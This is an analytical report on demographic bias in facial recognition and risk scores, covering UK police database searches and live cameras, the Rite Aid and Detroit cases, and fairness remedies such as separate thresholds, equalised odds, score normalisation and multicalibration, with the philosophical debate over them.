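The Home Office has defended its use of the software by pointing to the officers who check the results. A trained operator compares the returned photographs with the picture, and an investigating officer then reviews any match alongside the other evidence. The Home Office's *Summary* of the laboratory's test says that police are confident that training and established procedures protect the public from the bias. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw.

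That record is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on police forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes. It also leaves out an unknown number of people whom police questioned but did not arrest. The National Physical Laboratory did not test whether officers catch the software's errors, or whether they do so equally well for every group. If checking removed 90% of false matches in every group, the ratio of false matches between groups would stay the same.

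The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia, one of the developers whose search software showed no detectable gap in NIST's 2019 study. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm with a similar method. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, the algorithm has settings at which it searches accurately with no significant variation between demographic groups.

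Police may not use a fair setting even when one exists. The Cognitec software also has one, since it produced no false positives for any group at a threshold of 0.9. Police chiefs gave up a stricter threshold after a month because it produced too few leads. The Home Office says that evidence from the test will determine the recommended settings, but that police can consider changing them nationally as a matter of operational policy. A better algorithm should make police less tempted to loosen the threshold, because it loses fewer correct matches at a strict one.

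In December 2025, the Home Office expected to start using the new algorithm operationally in 2026, after further testing. In November 2026, inspectors still described a biased algorithm as a current problem.

### The 2026 inspection

After the laboratory's results, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine forces' use of the database. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectors' findings. UK police made 291,341 searches of recorded images in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. The inspectors' summary does not show how many of those searches found the right person.

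The inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. This weakens the Home Office's defence, which assumes that officers make these checks. They also found that forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of the reason. The algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and forces had kept custody images that they should have deleted.

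Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from real use because the necessary records are missing. For each search, an auditor would need to know the group of the person returned, the score, the threshold, the officer's decision and whether the match was correct. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body, which could insist on such records. For now, laboratory tests on volunteers provide better evidence about differences between groups than hundreds of thousands of real searches do.

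Searches produced a possible match 74% of the time, compared with 56% before forces raised the threshold in 2024. The two figures may cover different databases and mixes of pictures, so the increase does not prove that police loosened the threshold further. It does show that police did not go back to the strict setting, under which 14% of searches produced a possible match.

Police search the database more than 25,000 times a month, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the same inspectorate had urged forces to make more searches in 2025.

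### Live cameras in London

A false positive from a live camera harms the passer-by, as it did Shaun Thompson, rather than someone whose old custody photograph is in a database. The false positive identification rate therefore measures the harm directly.

The parliamentary research office POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, and police made 962 arrests. Of the alerts, 2,067 were correct and 10 were false, a positive predictive value of 99.5%. The false alert rate was 0.0003%, or roughly one in every 300,000 faces. Both figures are far better than any in the Cognitec test, though the software, threshold and database size all differ.

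POST gives the threshold as 0.6, while the force's log of deployments in 2026 gives 0.64. In a 2023 test of the software, which the Japanese company NEC makes, the National Physical Laboratory found that differences in false positives between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at 0.6 or above, but that Black people had more false positives than others at lower thresholds.

The force is right that ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people, are too few to measure the size of a gap. The long-run share of false alerts involving Black people could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. But chance alone is a poor explanation unless Black people, who are about 13.5% of London's population, made up a large share of the passers-by. If 40% of the faces scanned had been Black and every face had been equally likely to cause a false alert, eight or more of the ten would have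 involved Black people only about 1% of the time. If 50% had been Black, the figure would be about 5%.

Something other than biased software could still explain the alerts. The force chooses where to put the cameras, and some districts have a much larger Black population than London as a whole. The watchlists may also contain a high proportion of Black people, which would give Black passers-by more chances to match someone who looks like them. To separate these causes, an auditor would need to know the ethnic mix of the passers-by and of each watchlist. But passers-by's biometric data is deleted immediately, so there is no record from which to count them by ethnicity.

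Collecting enough false alerts to compare groups would take a long time. If a quarter of passers-by belonged to a group with twice everyone else's false alert rate, that group would account for 40% of false alerts instead of 25%. An auditor would need about 70 false alerts to detect that difference reliably, which at London's false alert rate would mean scanning more than 20 million faces. All forces in England and Wales scanned 13.3 million between 2015 and September 2025, according to an analysis by the consultancy Leapwise Advisory cited in Jacques (2025), *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*.

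The records also don't include false negatives. When a wanted person walks past without setting off an alert, nothing is recorded, so the force cannot tell from its deployments whether the cameras miss one group more than another. The counts of false alerts come from the force itself. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) compares a Green Party London Assembly member's own tracking of the deployments with the force's account. Outsiders can count deployments, but they have to rely on the police for what happened after each alert.

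### Essex and Western Australia

Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The pause is evidence that a force can find a possible problem by checking its own system before a regulator does. It doesn't show how large any gap between groups is, because the ICO describes the risks only as potential and was still working with the force on them.

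The ICO also audited other forces, and in August 2026 it reported inconsistent compliance with data protection law across five forces, with better results for live cameras than for searches of recorded images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The records on error rates show a similar contrast, as London publishes the threshold and the number of false alerts for every live deployment, while the national database's threshold remains secret.

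Police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces in a live trial in 2026 and got nine false alerts, each of which a person reviewed, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026). That is about one false alert for every 150,000 faces, twice London's rate, but with only nine false alerts in Western Australia and ten in London, the difference could be chance. Dividing the nine by sex, age and ethnicity would leave one or two in each group, so the trial cannot show whether the errors were spread evenly between them.

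### Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of American shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people staff had previously suspected of theft or other misconduct. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, accused it of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false positives, and employees acting on them followed customers around shops, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

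The complaint describes several causes besides the threshold. Rite Aid had a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, and many of the pictures were poor because they came from security cameras or employees' phones. The company did not test the software's accuracy before using it or track how often it was wrong. Some alerts were obviously implausible, as when the system matched customers to a person whose picture came from a shop thousands of miles away.

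The FTC found that false positives were more likely in Rite Aid shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. This compares neighbourhoods, so it does not give a rate for Black or Asian customers. The choice of shops added to the imbalance. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. Even software with equal error rates would have made most of its errors in those other areas.

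Nobody can calculate a false positive identification rate for Rite Aid because the number of customers the system scanned is not available. The case is therefore much weaker evidence than the British laboratory test about how one threshold affects different groups, though it is stronger evidence about what happens when an operator sets up a system without measuring its errors. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said that it had tried the technology in a limited number of shops and stopped more than three years earlier. It still accepted an order that bans it from using face recognition for security for five years.

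### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Police in the United States have arrested people after face searches returned the wrong person, including Robert Dillon. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* counted at least eight such arrests and found that police could have ruled out most of the suspects beforehand with basic steps such as checking alibis. The total is a minimum because cases usually become public through a lawsuit or a journalist's inquiry, and a defendant may never learn that the investigation began with a face search.

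An error rate cannot be calculated from the number of wrongful arrests alone. It requires the number of searches, the number that returned a wrong person, and the number in which police acted on the result. American police forces do not report these figures in any common form. Most of the people in the first wrongful arrests to become public were Black, which is consistent with biased software but also with police searching mainly for Black suspects.

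The *New York Times* reported in August 2023 that Detroit police ran about 125 face searches a year, almost entirely for Black men. Three people were by then known to have been wrongfully arrested there after a search, and all were Black. Nearly all the risk from these searches therefore fell on Black people, whether or not the software performed worse for them. Detroit's record cannot show whether it did, because there were almost no searches for white suspects for comparison.

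At 125 searches a year, the police would have made several hundred over the period, so the three wrongful arrests amount to a far higher rate per search than London's rate of false alerts per face scanned. When a search starts from a crime, the result goes straight to an investigator, while London's cameras scan people with no connection to any crime, nearly all of whom set off no alert.

In one of the Detroit cases, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman on the security footage was not visibly pregnant. The victim had picked her photograph from a line-up that police put together after the face search. A stricter threshold might have kept her photograph out of the results, but many American searches apply no threshold, so only the investigation can prevent such an error.

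In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had arrested in front of his family over a theft of watches. Under the settlement, police may not arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. Campaigners at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, consider such limits inadequate. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) argues that the technology is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate, so changing the threshold would not resolve his objection.

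## Experiments with separate thresholds, stricter thresholds and better scores

An operator who finds that one group gets many more false positives can set a separate threshold for each group, raise the common threshold, or improve the scores. Researchers have tried all three on real records. Most recalculated past decisions instead of changing a live system, so their results depend on their assumptions about outcomes and costs.

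### How separate thresholds equalise error rates

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a widely used method for choosing separate thresholds. The method changes only how the operator turns the trained model's scores into decisions. The operator needs the score, group and true outcome of many past cases to set the thresholds, but only the score and group to decide a new case.

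The method starts with an ROC curve for each group. Changing a group's threshold moves the group along its curve. Equalised odds requires all groups to be at the same point, so simple thresholds can achieve it only where the curves meet.

Group B's scores are group A's moved up by half a unit, so the two groups have the same curve. Separate thresholds, such as 2.33 for A and 2.83 for B, therefore make both error rates equal across the groups.

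A group with less informative scores has a lower curve. One example is the earlier group, here called H, whose scores had the same averages as A's but were more spread out. No threshold for H can match A's results.

The operator can satisfy equalised odds by randomising some decisions in A. It sets two thresholds for A, flags everyone above the upper one and nobody below the lower one, and flags those in between with a fixed probability. In an extreme version, the system flags everyone in A who scores at least 2.66 and a random 5% of the rest of the group. A's false positive rate rises to 5.4% and its miss rate to 35%, the same as H's at the common threshold of 2.41. This satisfies equalised odds, but H's members are no better off, and the system makes more mistakes about A's members.

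In general, the best combination available under equalised odds is on the lowest of the groups' curves, so the group with the worst scores limits accuracy for everyone. Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which equalises only one error rate, the share of deserving people whom the system turns down. This takes one threshold per group and no coin flips.

The coin flip is hard to justify to the people it affects. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that everyone between the two thresholds gets the same odds whatever their score, while people with nearly identical scores on either side of a threshold are treated differently. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) adds that a loan applicant in the random band could ask the bank to rerun the model until it approved the loan, so only the lower threshold would have any effect. A bank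 could prevent this by storing the first result, but that would not address the objection of Chen, Johansson and Sontag, who consider it unethical to randomise predictions of how ill a patient is (*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, 2018).

The method also cannot show whether a gap needs correcting. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases in which scores, groups and outcomes follow the same statistical pattern. In one, the score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, it uses only income, which directly affects whether the person repays a loan. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but a test based only on scores, groups and outcomes gives the same result for both.

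### The credit-score experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested several rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. They counted a person as a defaulter if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which matches a common cut-off of 620 for the best loans. Under this assumption, a loan to a defaulter costs the lender about 4.6 times as much as refusing a reliable borrower.

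| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, where 82% of that group's people do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, so that equal shares of reliable borrowers qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per group, with random decisions between them, so that equal shares of reliable borrowers and equal shares of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
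| Demographic parity | One per group, so that equal shares of all members qualify | 69.8% |

The most profitable rule also used separate thresholds, because borrowers with the same credit score defaulted at different rates in different groups. Under both that rule and the race-blind one, reliable Black borrowers found it much harder to qualify than other reliable borrowers. Separate thresholds therefore narrow a gap only if the operator sets them for that purpose.

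Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because the lender could not use the score's greater accuracy in predicting white people's defaults. It had to judge every group no more accurately than the group with the worst predictions. It also lent more cautiously, so people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

The profit figures are useful for comparing rules, not for forecasting what a lender would earn. The researchers counted default on any account, rather than on a single new loan, because a higher default rate makes the differences between the rules easier to see. At the 620 cut-off, the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2%. They also treated the 2003 figures as exact and did not consider whether applicants would behave differently under new rules.

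Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender should bear the cost of poor predictions because the lender, unlike the applicants, can pay to improve them. They recommend their method only when better features and more data are no longer available.

### Pretrial detention in Broward County

The downside of equal error rates is harder to accept when it falls on the public. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimated this downside for decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. The study used ProPublica's Broward County data on 3,377 Black and white defendants, and counted an arrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome to prevent.

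Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is a single threshold for everyone, as in the earlier calculation of expected losses. The court detains each defendant whose probability of committing a violent crime if released is at least the loss from detaining one person, measured in violent crimes.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that if the groups must have equal false positive rates, the best rule still uses thresholds but usually needs a different one for each race. If a rule detained some lower-risk members of a group while releasing some higher-risk ones, swapping equal numbers of the two would reduce the number of non-offenders detained. The rule could then detain more high-risk people and stop more crime at the same false positive rate.

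They trained their own risk model without using race and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS scored 5 or more for violent crime. With a single threshold, the court would detain 32% of the Black defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime and 14% of the white defendants who were not. The table gives the estimated effects of removing different gaps.

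| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants. With equal false positive rates, 42 of those 300 are people whom the single threshold would release, and the court releases 42 higher-risk people in their place.

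The calculation assumes that every detention is equally burdensome and every violent crime equally harmful. It leaves out any long-term effects of jail, such as a lost job that makes later crime more likely. It also uses arrests to measure crime, which the researchers consider less of a problem for violent offences than for minor ones.

The single threshold is the best rule by the measure Corbett-Davies and colleagues use, so no other rule can do better. The size of the increase is informative only for a court that keeps detaining 30% of defendants. A court could instead detain fewer people from both groups, or use community supervision to make a false positive less harmful. They mention both options but do not estimate their effects.

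Their result assumes that scores accurately estimate risk. When one group's scores are too high, separate thresholds can reduce errors overall. Suppose that group B makes up 10% of positives and 10% of negatives. With the common threshold of 2.41, the system misses about 26% of all positives at an overall false positive rate of 1%. With thresholds of 2.33 for A and 2.83 for B, the overall false positive rate is still 1% and the system misses only 25% of all positives, but the share of B's positives it misses rises from 14% to 25%.

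Separate thresholds also equalise only the measure the operator chooses. Arthur, Yussif and colleagues (2026), in *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes*, set thresholds by sex so that a model predicted high incomes for equal shares of women and men. But the share of actual high earners the model identified differed between the sexes by about 22 percentage points.

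### A stricter threshold for everyone

An operator can keep one threshold for everyone and raise it until the false match rate is acceptable even for the worst-off group. Grother and colleagues work through an example in which a border authority wants a false match rate of 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. It chooses a threshold that gives group X this rate. An audit then finds that the rate for group Y is 0.001, five times the target. The authority raises the threshold until Y's rate falls to 0.0002.

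The higher threshold applies to everyone, so the system rejects more genuine travellers in both groups. X's false match rate also drops below the target, which was not required. The increase in rejections depends on how steeply each group's error rates change with the threshold.

Invented bell curves can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose X's scores for different people have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A false match rate of 0.0002 then requires a threshold of 3.54. Y's scores are 0.45 higher, so the authority must raise the threshold to 3.99 to get the same rate in Y. Suppose also that scores for two photographs of the same person average 6 in X and 6.45 in Y, with the same standard deviation.

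| | Threshold 3.54 | Threshold 3.99 |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate in X | 0.0002 | 0.00003 |
| False match rate in Y | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Genuine travellers rejected in X | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Genuine travellers rejected in Y | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The extra rejections fall more heavily on X, whose false match rate was already on target. The ratio between the groups' false match rates also rises from 5 to about 6, although both rates are much lower.

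Grother and colleagues add that a high false match rate in one group may be tolerable if its members are rare, such as elderly people at a nightclub. That is reasonable for identity checks at a door, but a small group size does not protect an innocent person in a police search.

On good photographs, a stricter threshold can lose few correct matches. In the British laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed most of the false positives for Black women and lost under 2% of correct matches. Operators may still refuse to accept that loss, as UK police chiefs did when they reversed a stricter setting.

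### Thresholds that depend on the traveller

A border gate could instead use a different threshold for each demographic group. The passport would record that its holder is, for example, a middle-aged South Asian woman, and the gate would look up the threshold for that group. This would work for honest travellers, but Grother and colleagues doubt it would be secure.

An impostor who knew that thresholds varied might look for a passport with a low one. If criminals learned that a particular country's passports had low thresholds, a black market in stolen passports could develop there. Impostors tend to choose documents from people of their own age, sex and ethnicity, often people in their own community, so varying the thresholds would reward something they already do.

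This objection is weaker than it appears. The authority would give a low threshold to a group whose members the software seldom confuses, and if it set the threshold correctly, impostors from that group would succeed no more often than impostors from any other. Under a common threshold, an impostor from a group with a high false match rate already has an advantage. An impostor could still gain an advantage by using a passport from another group if the software often confused the two groups, so the authority would also have to test pairs of people from different groups.

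A stronger objection is that the operator, instead of the developer, would have to test the software on every group, choose the thresholds, collect demographic information and build it into the system. A live camera would be even harder to adapt. Passers-by do not present a passport, so the software would have to guess each person's race and sex from the face, and those guesses could also be less accurate for some groups. Separate thresholds may also be unfair or unlawful.

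### Training data and extra measurements

If the scores themselves improve, an operator may not need to choose between groups. Grother and colleagues suggest that developers train face recognition on faces from more parts of the world, because many Chinese algorithms do not have the raised false positive rates on Chinese faces that other algorithms do. Developers without such data could change what training minimises so that it penalises gaps between groups. Neither suggestion comes with a controlled test. The results from Chinese algorithms show that a gap can shrink for one group, but not that one algorithm could close the gaps for every group at once.

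A system could also require both the face and the iris to match. Iris patterns differ even between identical twins, whom face recognition software regularly confuses. Grother and colleagues cite a 2019 Department of Homeland Security study in which false iris matches were no more common between people of the same age, sex and race than between other people. Requiring both matches could work at a border, but photographing an iris from a distance is difficult and expensive, so it would do little for street cameras.

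### Normalising scores

Normalisation adjusts a face score according to how strongly the face resembles other people. A common version compares the photograph on file with photographs of a set of strangers, called a cohort, and calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the resulting scores. It then replaces the original score *s* with (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*. A face that looks fairly similar to many strangers has a high *μ*, so it needs a higher original score to count as a match.

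Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, found that this version did not make results fairer at strict thresholds. One likely reason is that realistic impostors resemble the person they imitate, while most strangers in a mixed cohort differ from that person in sex or ethnicity. The researchers therefore calculated *μ* and *σ* from pairs of different people within each group, which generally improved fairness across five face recognition networks without making them less accurate.

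Using one *μ* and *σ* per group is mathematically the same as setting separate thresholds, because a normalised score reaches the threshold *t* exactly when the original score reaches *μ* + *t* × *σ*. For example, if *μ* is 0.05 and *σ* is 0.10 in one group, and 0.10 and 0.12 in another, a normalised threshold of 4 corresponds to an original threshold of 0.45 for the first group and 0.58 for the second. The system has to know the group of the person on file, and the doubts about thresholds based on a traveller's group apply here too.

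The study also found that adjusting only the scores for pairs of different people brought the groups' false match rates closer together but could push apart the scores of genuine pairs. Linghu and colleagues therefore also tried methods that adjust both sets of scores. They measured fairness at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, about 30 times looser than the rate in NIST's group tables, so the improvement may not carry over to stricter settings.

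Database searches have an advantage here because the database provides many strangers for comparison and the software needs no group labels. This is the most promising remedy for police searches, but it depends on buying software that works this way.

### More data for the badly measured group

Chen and colleagues divide the gap between two groups' error rates into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available information, and only new variables can reduce it. Bias is the error from a model too rigid to fit the group, and a more flexible model can reduce it. Variance is the error due to the particular sample the model learned from, and more training data can reduce it.

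One experiment used census records and a model that predicted which people earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between women and men by 40%. The researchers then fitted a curve to the results and estimated that, with unlimited data, the gap would still be about 4 percentage points for false negative rates and about 8 for false positive rates.

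With the full training set, the false positive rate was already 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, a gap of about 8 points. More data of the same kind would therefore barely change that gap. This fits the theorems, because men in the data were much more likely to earn over $50,000, and a larger sample does not change a difference in base rates.

New variables might reduce errors more for some people than for others. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the women who earned over $50,000 but only 16% of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available information explained managers' pay better for men, so more detailed job categories might narrow the gap.

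They also found that training a separate model for each group made predictions worse for both groups, because each model learned from fewer people. An operator who wants to help a small group should therefore usually add data about that group to a shared model.

The same approach was also applied to predicting deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Overall error rates were very different for Hispanic and Black patients, although similar shares of them died (10.3% and 10.9%). Base rates therefore probably don't explain the difference, and the hospital has reason to look for missing information.

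### Multicalibration

Calibrating a score separately for women and men, and then for each race, can still leave it too high for Black women. Multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once. Among the people in each group whose scores fall in a given range, the average score must be close to the share who are truly positive.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the gap between a set of people's average score and their actual rate of positives by their share of the population, and limits the result. Suppose that 1% of the population belongs to a certain group and has scores between 0.6 and 0.7, with an average of 0.65, but only 50% of them are positive. The discrepancy counts as 0.01 × 0.15, or 0.0015. If the limit were 0.0015 for everyone, scores could be off by 15 percentage points for this 1%, but by only half a point for a set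 of people 30 times as large. *MCGrad* makes the limit stricter for smaller groups, but a small group's scores can still be further off than a large group's.

An algorithm developed at Meta corrects an existing model. It trains a series of decision trees on the same features plus the model's score to find combinations of features and scores where predictions are wrong. A correction in one place can create an error elsewhere, so the algorithm repeats the process until results on held-out data stop improving. It needs only a list of features, whereas earlier methods required someone to list the groups in advance.

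Meta uses the algorithm in hundreds of models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed a standard correction, which rescales all scores with a single curve, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, overall calibration improved in 86.0% and a general measure of prediction error improved in 88.7%. Fairer calibration therefore does not have to make a model less accurate. However, these figures are for whole populations and do not measure gaps in error rates between demographic groups.

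Multicalibration would correct a risk score that ignores sex and is therefore too high for women. It would not equalise false positive rates, which can differ even when scores are perfectly calibrated, as in groups C and D. The correction also depends on which groups the tester examines. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) evaluates a fixed list of groups that may overlap, and corrects the group and score range with the largest discrepancy. Its software lets the tester set a minimum group size, which could exclude the people whose scores are least reliable.

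### Black women and other intersections

Correcting a gap for one attribute can miss or worsen a problem for people who belong to two groups, such as Black women. In face searches, Grother and colleagues found that many algorithms, but not all, had a false positive rate about ten times as high for Black women as for the comparison group at the same threshold.

In the British laboratory test, nearly all the false positives for Black volunteers at a threshold of 0.80 came from searches for women. If police set a stricter threshold for all Black people, they would miss correct matches for Black men, even though searches for Black men produced few false positives.

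In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) measured how often this sort of problem occurs in four prediction tasks based on American census surveys, such as predicting income and employment. For every case in which a method narrowed the gap between races or between sexes by at least one percentage point, Tomar checked whether results got worse for combinations of race and sex.

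Separate thresholds that aimed at equalised odds made those results worse in 94.2% of cases. Small subgroups vary a lot by chance, though. When Tomar reran the ordinary model with different random choices and no correction, the results were worse in 55.0% of cases. Two methods that changed the training data made them worse in 36.2% and 29.6% of cases.

Most of the excess came from corrections that no sensible operator would use. Separate thresholds reduced overall accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, and only 1.7% of the cases (256) stayed within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy. Of those 256, 61.7% had worse results for some combination of race and sex, which is not clearly different from 55.0% in a sample that small.

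The worst-off subgroup's accuracy also fell by the same 13.3 points, so the loss was not concentrated on that subgroup. Tomar calls this levelling down, which is what happened to group A when the operator added random flags to match group H. There is stronger evidence that the corrections often changed which subgroup did worst. This happened in 73.4% of the cases with worse results, compared with 58.4% when Tomar only reran the ordinary model. An operator who checks only the subgroup that did worst before the correction could therefore miss the one that does worst afterwards.

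Small numbers make these checks difficult. Linghu and colleagues did not test combinations of sex and ethnicity because some would have contained too few photographs. Tomar left out any subgroup with fewer than 25 people in the test data. As a result, the least is known about how any of these remedies affect the smallest combinations.

| Remedy | What the operator needs to know | Whom it helps | Whom it costs |
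|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Each person's group, and each group's error rates at different thresholds | People in the group with more errors of the kind the operator equalises | The operator or the public, and people who face more of the other kind of error |
| Equalised odds with coin flips | Each person's group, and each group's full ROC curve | People in groups that a common threshold puts at a disadvantage, if their scores are informative enough | People in groups with more accurate scores, who get extra errors at random |
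| A stricter common threshold | Error rates for the worst-off group at the threshold in use | Negatives in every group, especially the worst-off one | Genuine users whom the system rejects, and anyone who relies on it to catch positives |
| Normalisation by group | The group of the person on file, and a set of photographs from each group | People in groups with high false match rates | People in those groups whose genuine matches now fall below the threshold |
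| Normalisation against a database | A database of other faces, but no group labels | People whom a search would otherwise falsely match | The operator, who may have to buy different software |
| More data or new variables | Whether the gap comes from noise, bias or variance | People whom the model predicts badly, and often everyone | The operator, who pays for the data, and the people who have to provide it |
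| Multicalibration | True outcomes, and the features that define the groups | People whose scores are too high or too low for their actual risk | People who benefited from inaccurate scores |

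## The moral and legal argument over separate thresholds

Under separate thresholds, two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. Some writers call this discrimination, and others call it the fairest way to distribute a system's errors. They mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the operator should give equal treatment to people with the same score or to people who are in fact innocent, creditworthy or healthy.

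### Treating equal risk equally

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that an operator should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar estimates similarly. On this view, a court that detains every defendant whose chance of committing a violent crime is at least 30% has judged that this much danger justifies the harm of jail, and it would need a reason to judge differently for another race. If it used thresholds of 25% for white defendants and 35% for Black defendants, it would jail a white defendant with a 30% risk and release a Black defendant with the same risk. The white defendant could complain that the court valued their freedom less.

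The philosopher Robert Long goes further in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), arguing that equal false positive rates are morally irrelevant. One reason to agree is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. In the earlier example, the system flagged 200 of the 600 negatives in group C, a false positive rate of 33%. Suppose police began arresting another 400 members of C for trivial offences, all of them negatives who scored zero. The rate would fall to 20%, but nobody the system had flagged would be better off.

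Brian Hedden, another philosopher, gave the best-known example for this position in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Each person holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The people go into two rooms at random. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. An algorithm uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above one half.

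Everyone then flips their coin, and the results match the labels exactly. In room A, 9 of the 12 coins labelled 0.75 land heads, as does 1 of the 8 labelled 0.125. In room B, 6 of the coins labelled 0.6 and 4 of those labelled 0.4 land heads. Ten of the 20 coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. Counting heads as the positive outcome gives these results:

| Standard | Room A | Room B |
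|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | Yes | Yes |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct share of "heads" predictions | 75% | 60% |
| Correct share of "tails" predictions | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positives per false negative | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |
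| Average score of those who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

In Hedden's example, an algorithm predicts coin flips for people in different rooms. It meets the calibration standard of fairness but fails the other ten. The impossibility theorems cannot explain these failures, because the rooms have equal base rates. Yet the algorithm ignores which room a person is in, treats identical coins identically, and predicts as well as anyone could without seeing the future. Hedden concludes that none of the ten standards it fails is necessary for fairness.

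The example refutes the claim that unequal false positive rates are always unfair. It does not show that they are poor evidence of unfairness in practice, because the algorithm in the example is given each coin's true chance, while a court's risk score is based on arrest records and a developer's choice of variables. If someone had misprinted the labels in one room of the example, a gap in false positive rates might be the first sign of the error.

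A second reply is that people care when a system keeps misjudging their ethnic group, but nobody cares which room they were in. Replacing the rooms with ethnic groups would not change the numbers. Hedden accepts that a fair prediction can contribute to an unjust decision or result from an unjust society, but he locates that injustice outside the algorithm. This distinction matters less for an operator, since the same organisation often chooses the algorithm and acts on its predictions.

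### Treating innocent people equally

The law professor Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that calibration is the wrong test of fairness. A score that means the same thing in every group helps an official know what to believe about a person, but in her view fairness mostly concerns what the official then does. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A society that thinks it worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one should accept several false negatives for each false positive. If the ratio differs by race, the system may be giving less weight to innocent people of one race.

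In the Broward data, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants.

Defenders of a common threshold can point to groups C and D, which had calibrated scores and were held to the same threshold. The system made two false positives for every miss in C and one false positive for every two misses in D, only because more people in C had high scores. Hellman allows for this by treating an unequal balance between the two kinds of error as a reason to suspect unfairness, which someone then has to investigate. On this reading, Hellman's position is compatible with Hedden's example and gives auditors a use for error rates.

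Defenders of equalised odds argue that two defendants who would not reoffend are alike in the respect that ought to matter, and that neither deserves a greater risk of jail than the other.

The usual answer is that a judge cannot treat future non-offenders alike, because nobody knows at the time who they are. That answer is weaker for face recognition. Shaun Thompson was not the man on the watchlist when the cameras scanned him, and an officer could establish this within minutes, so his claim to be treated like any other innocent passer-by did not depend on a prediction.

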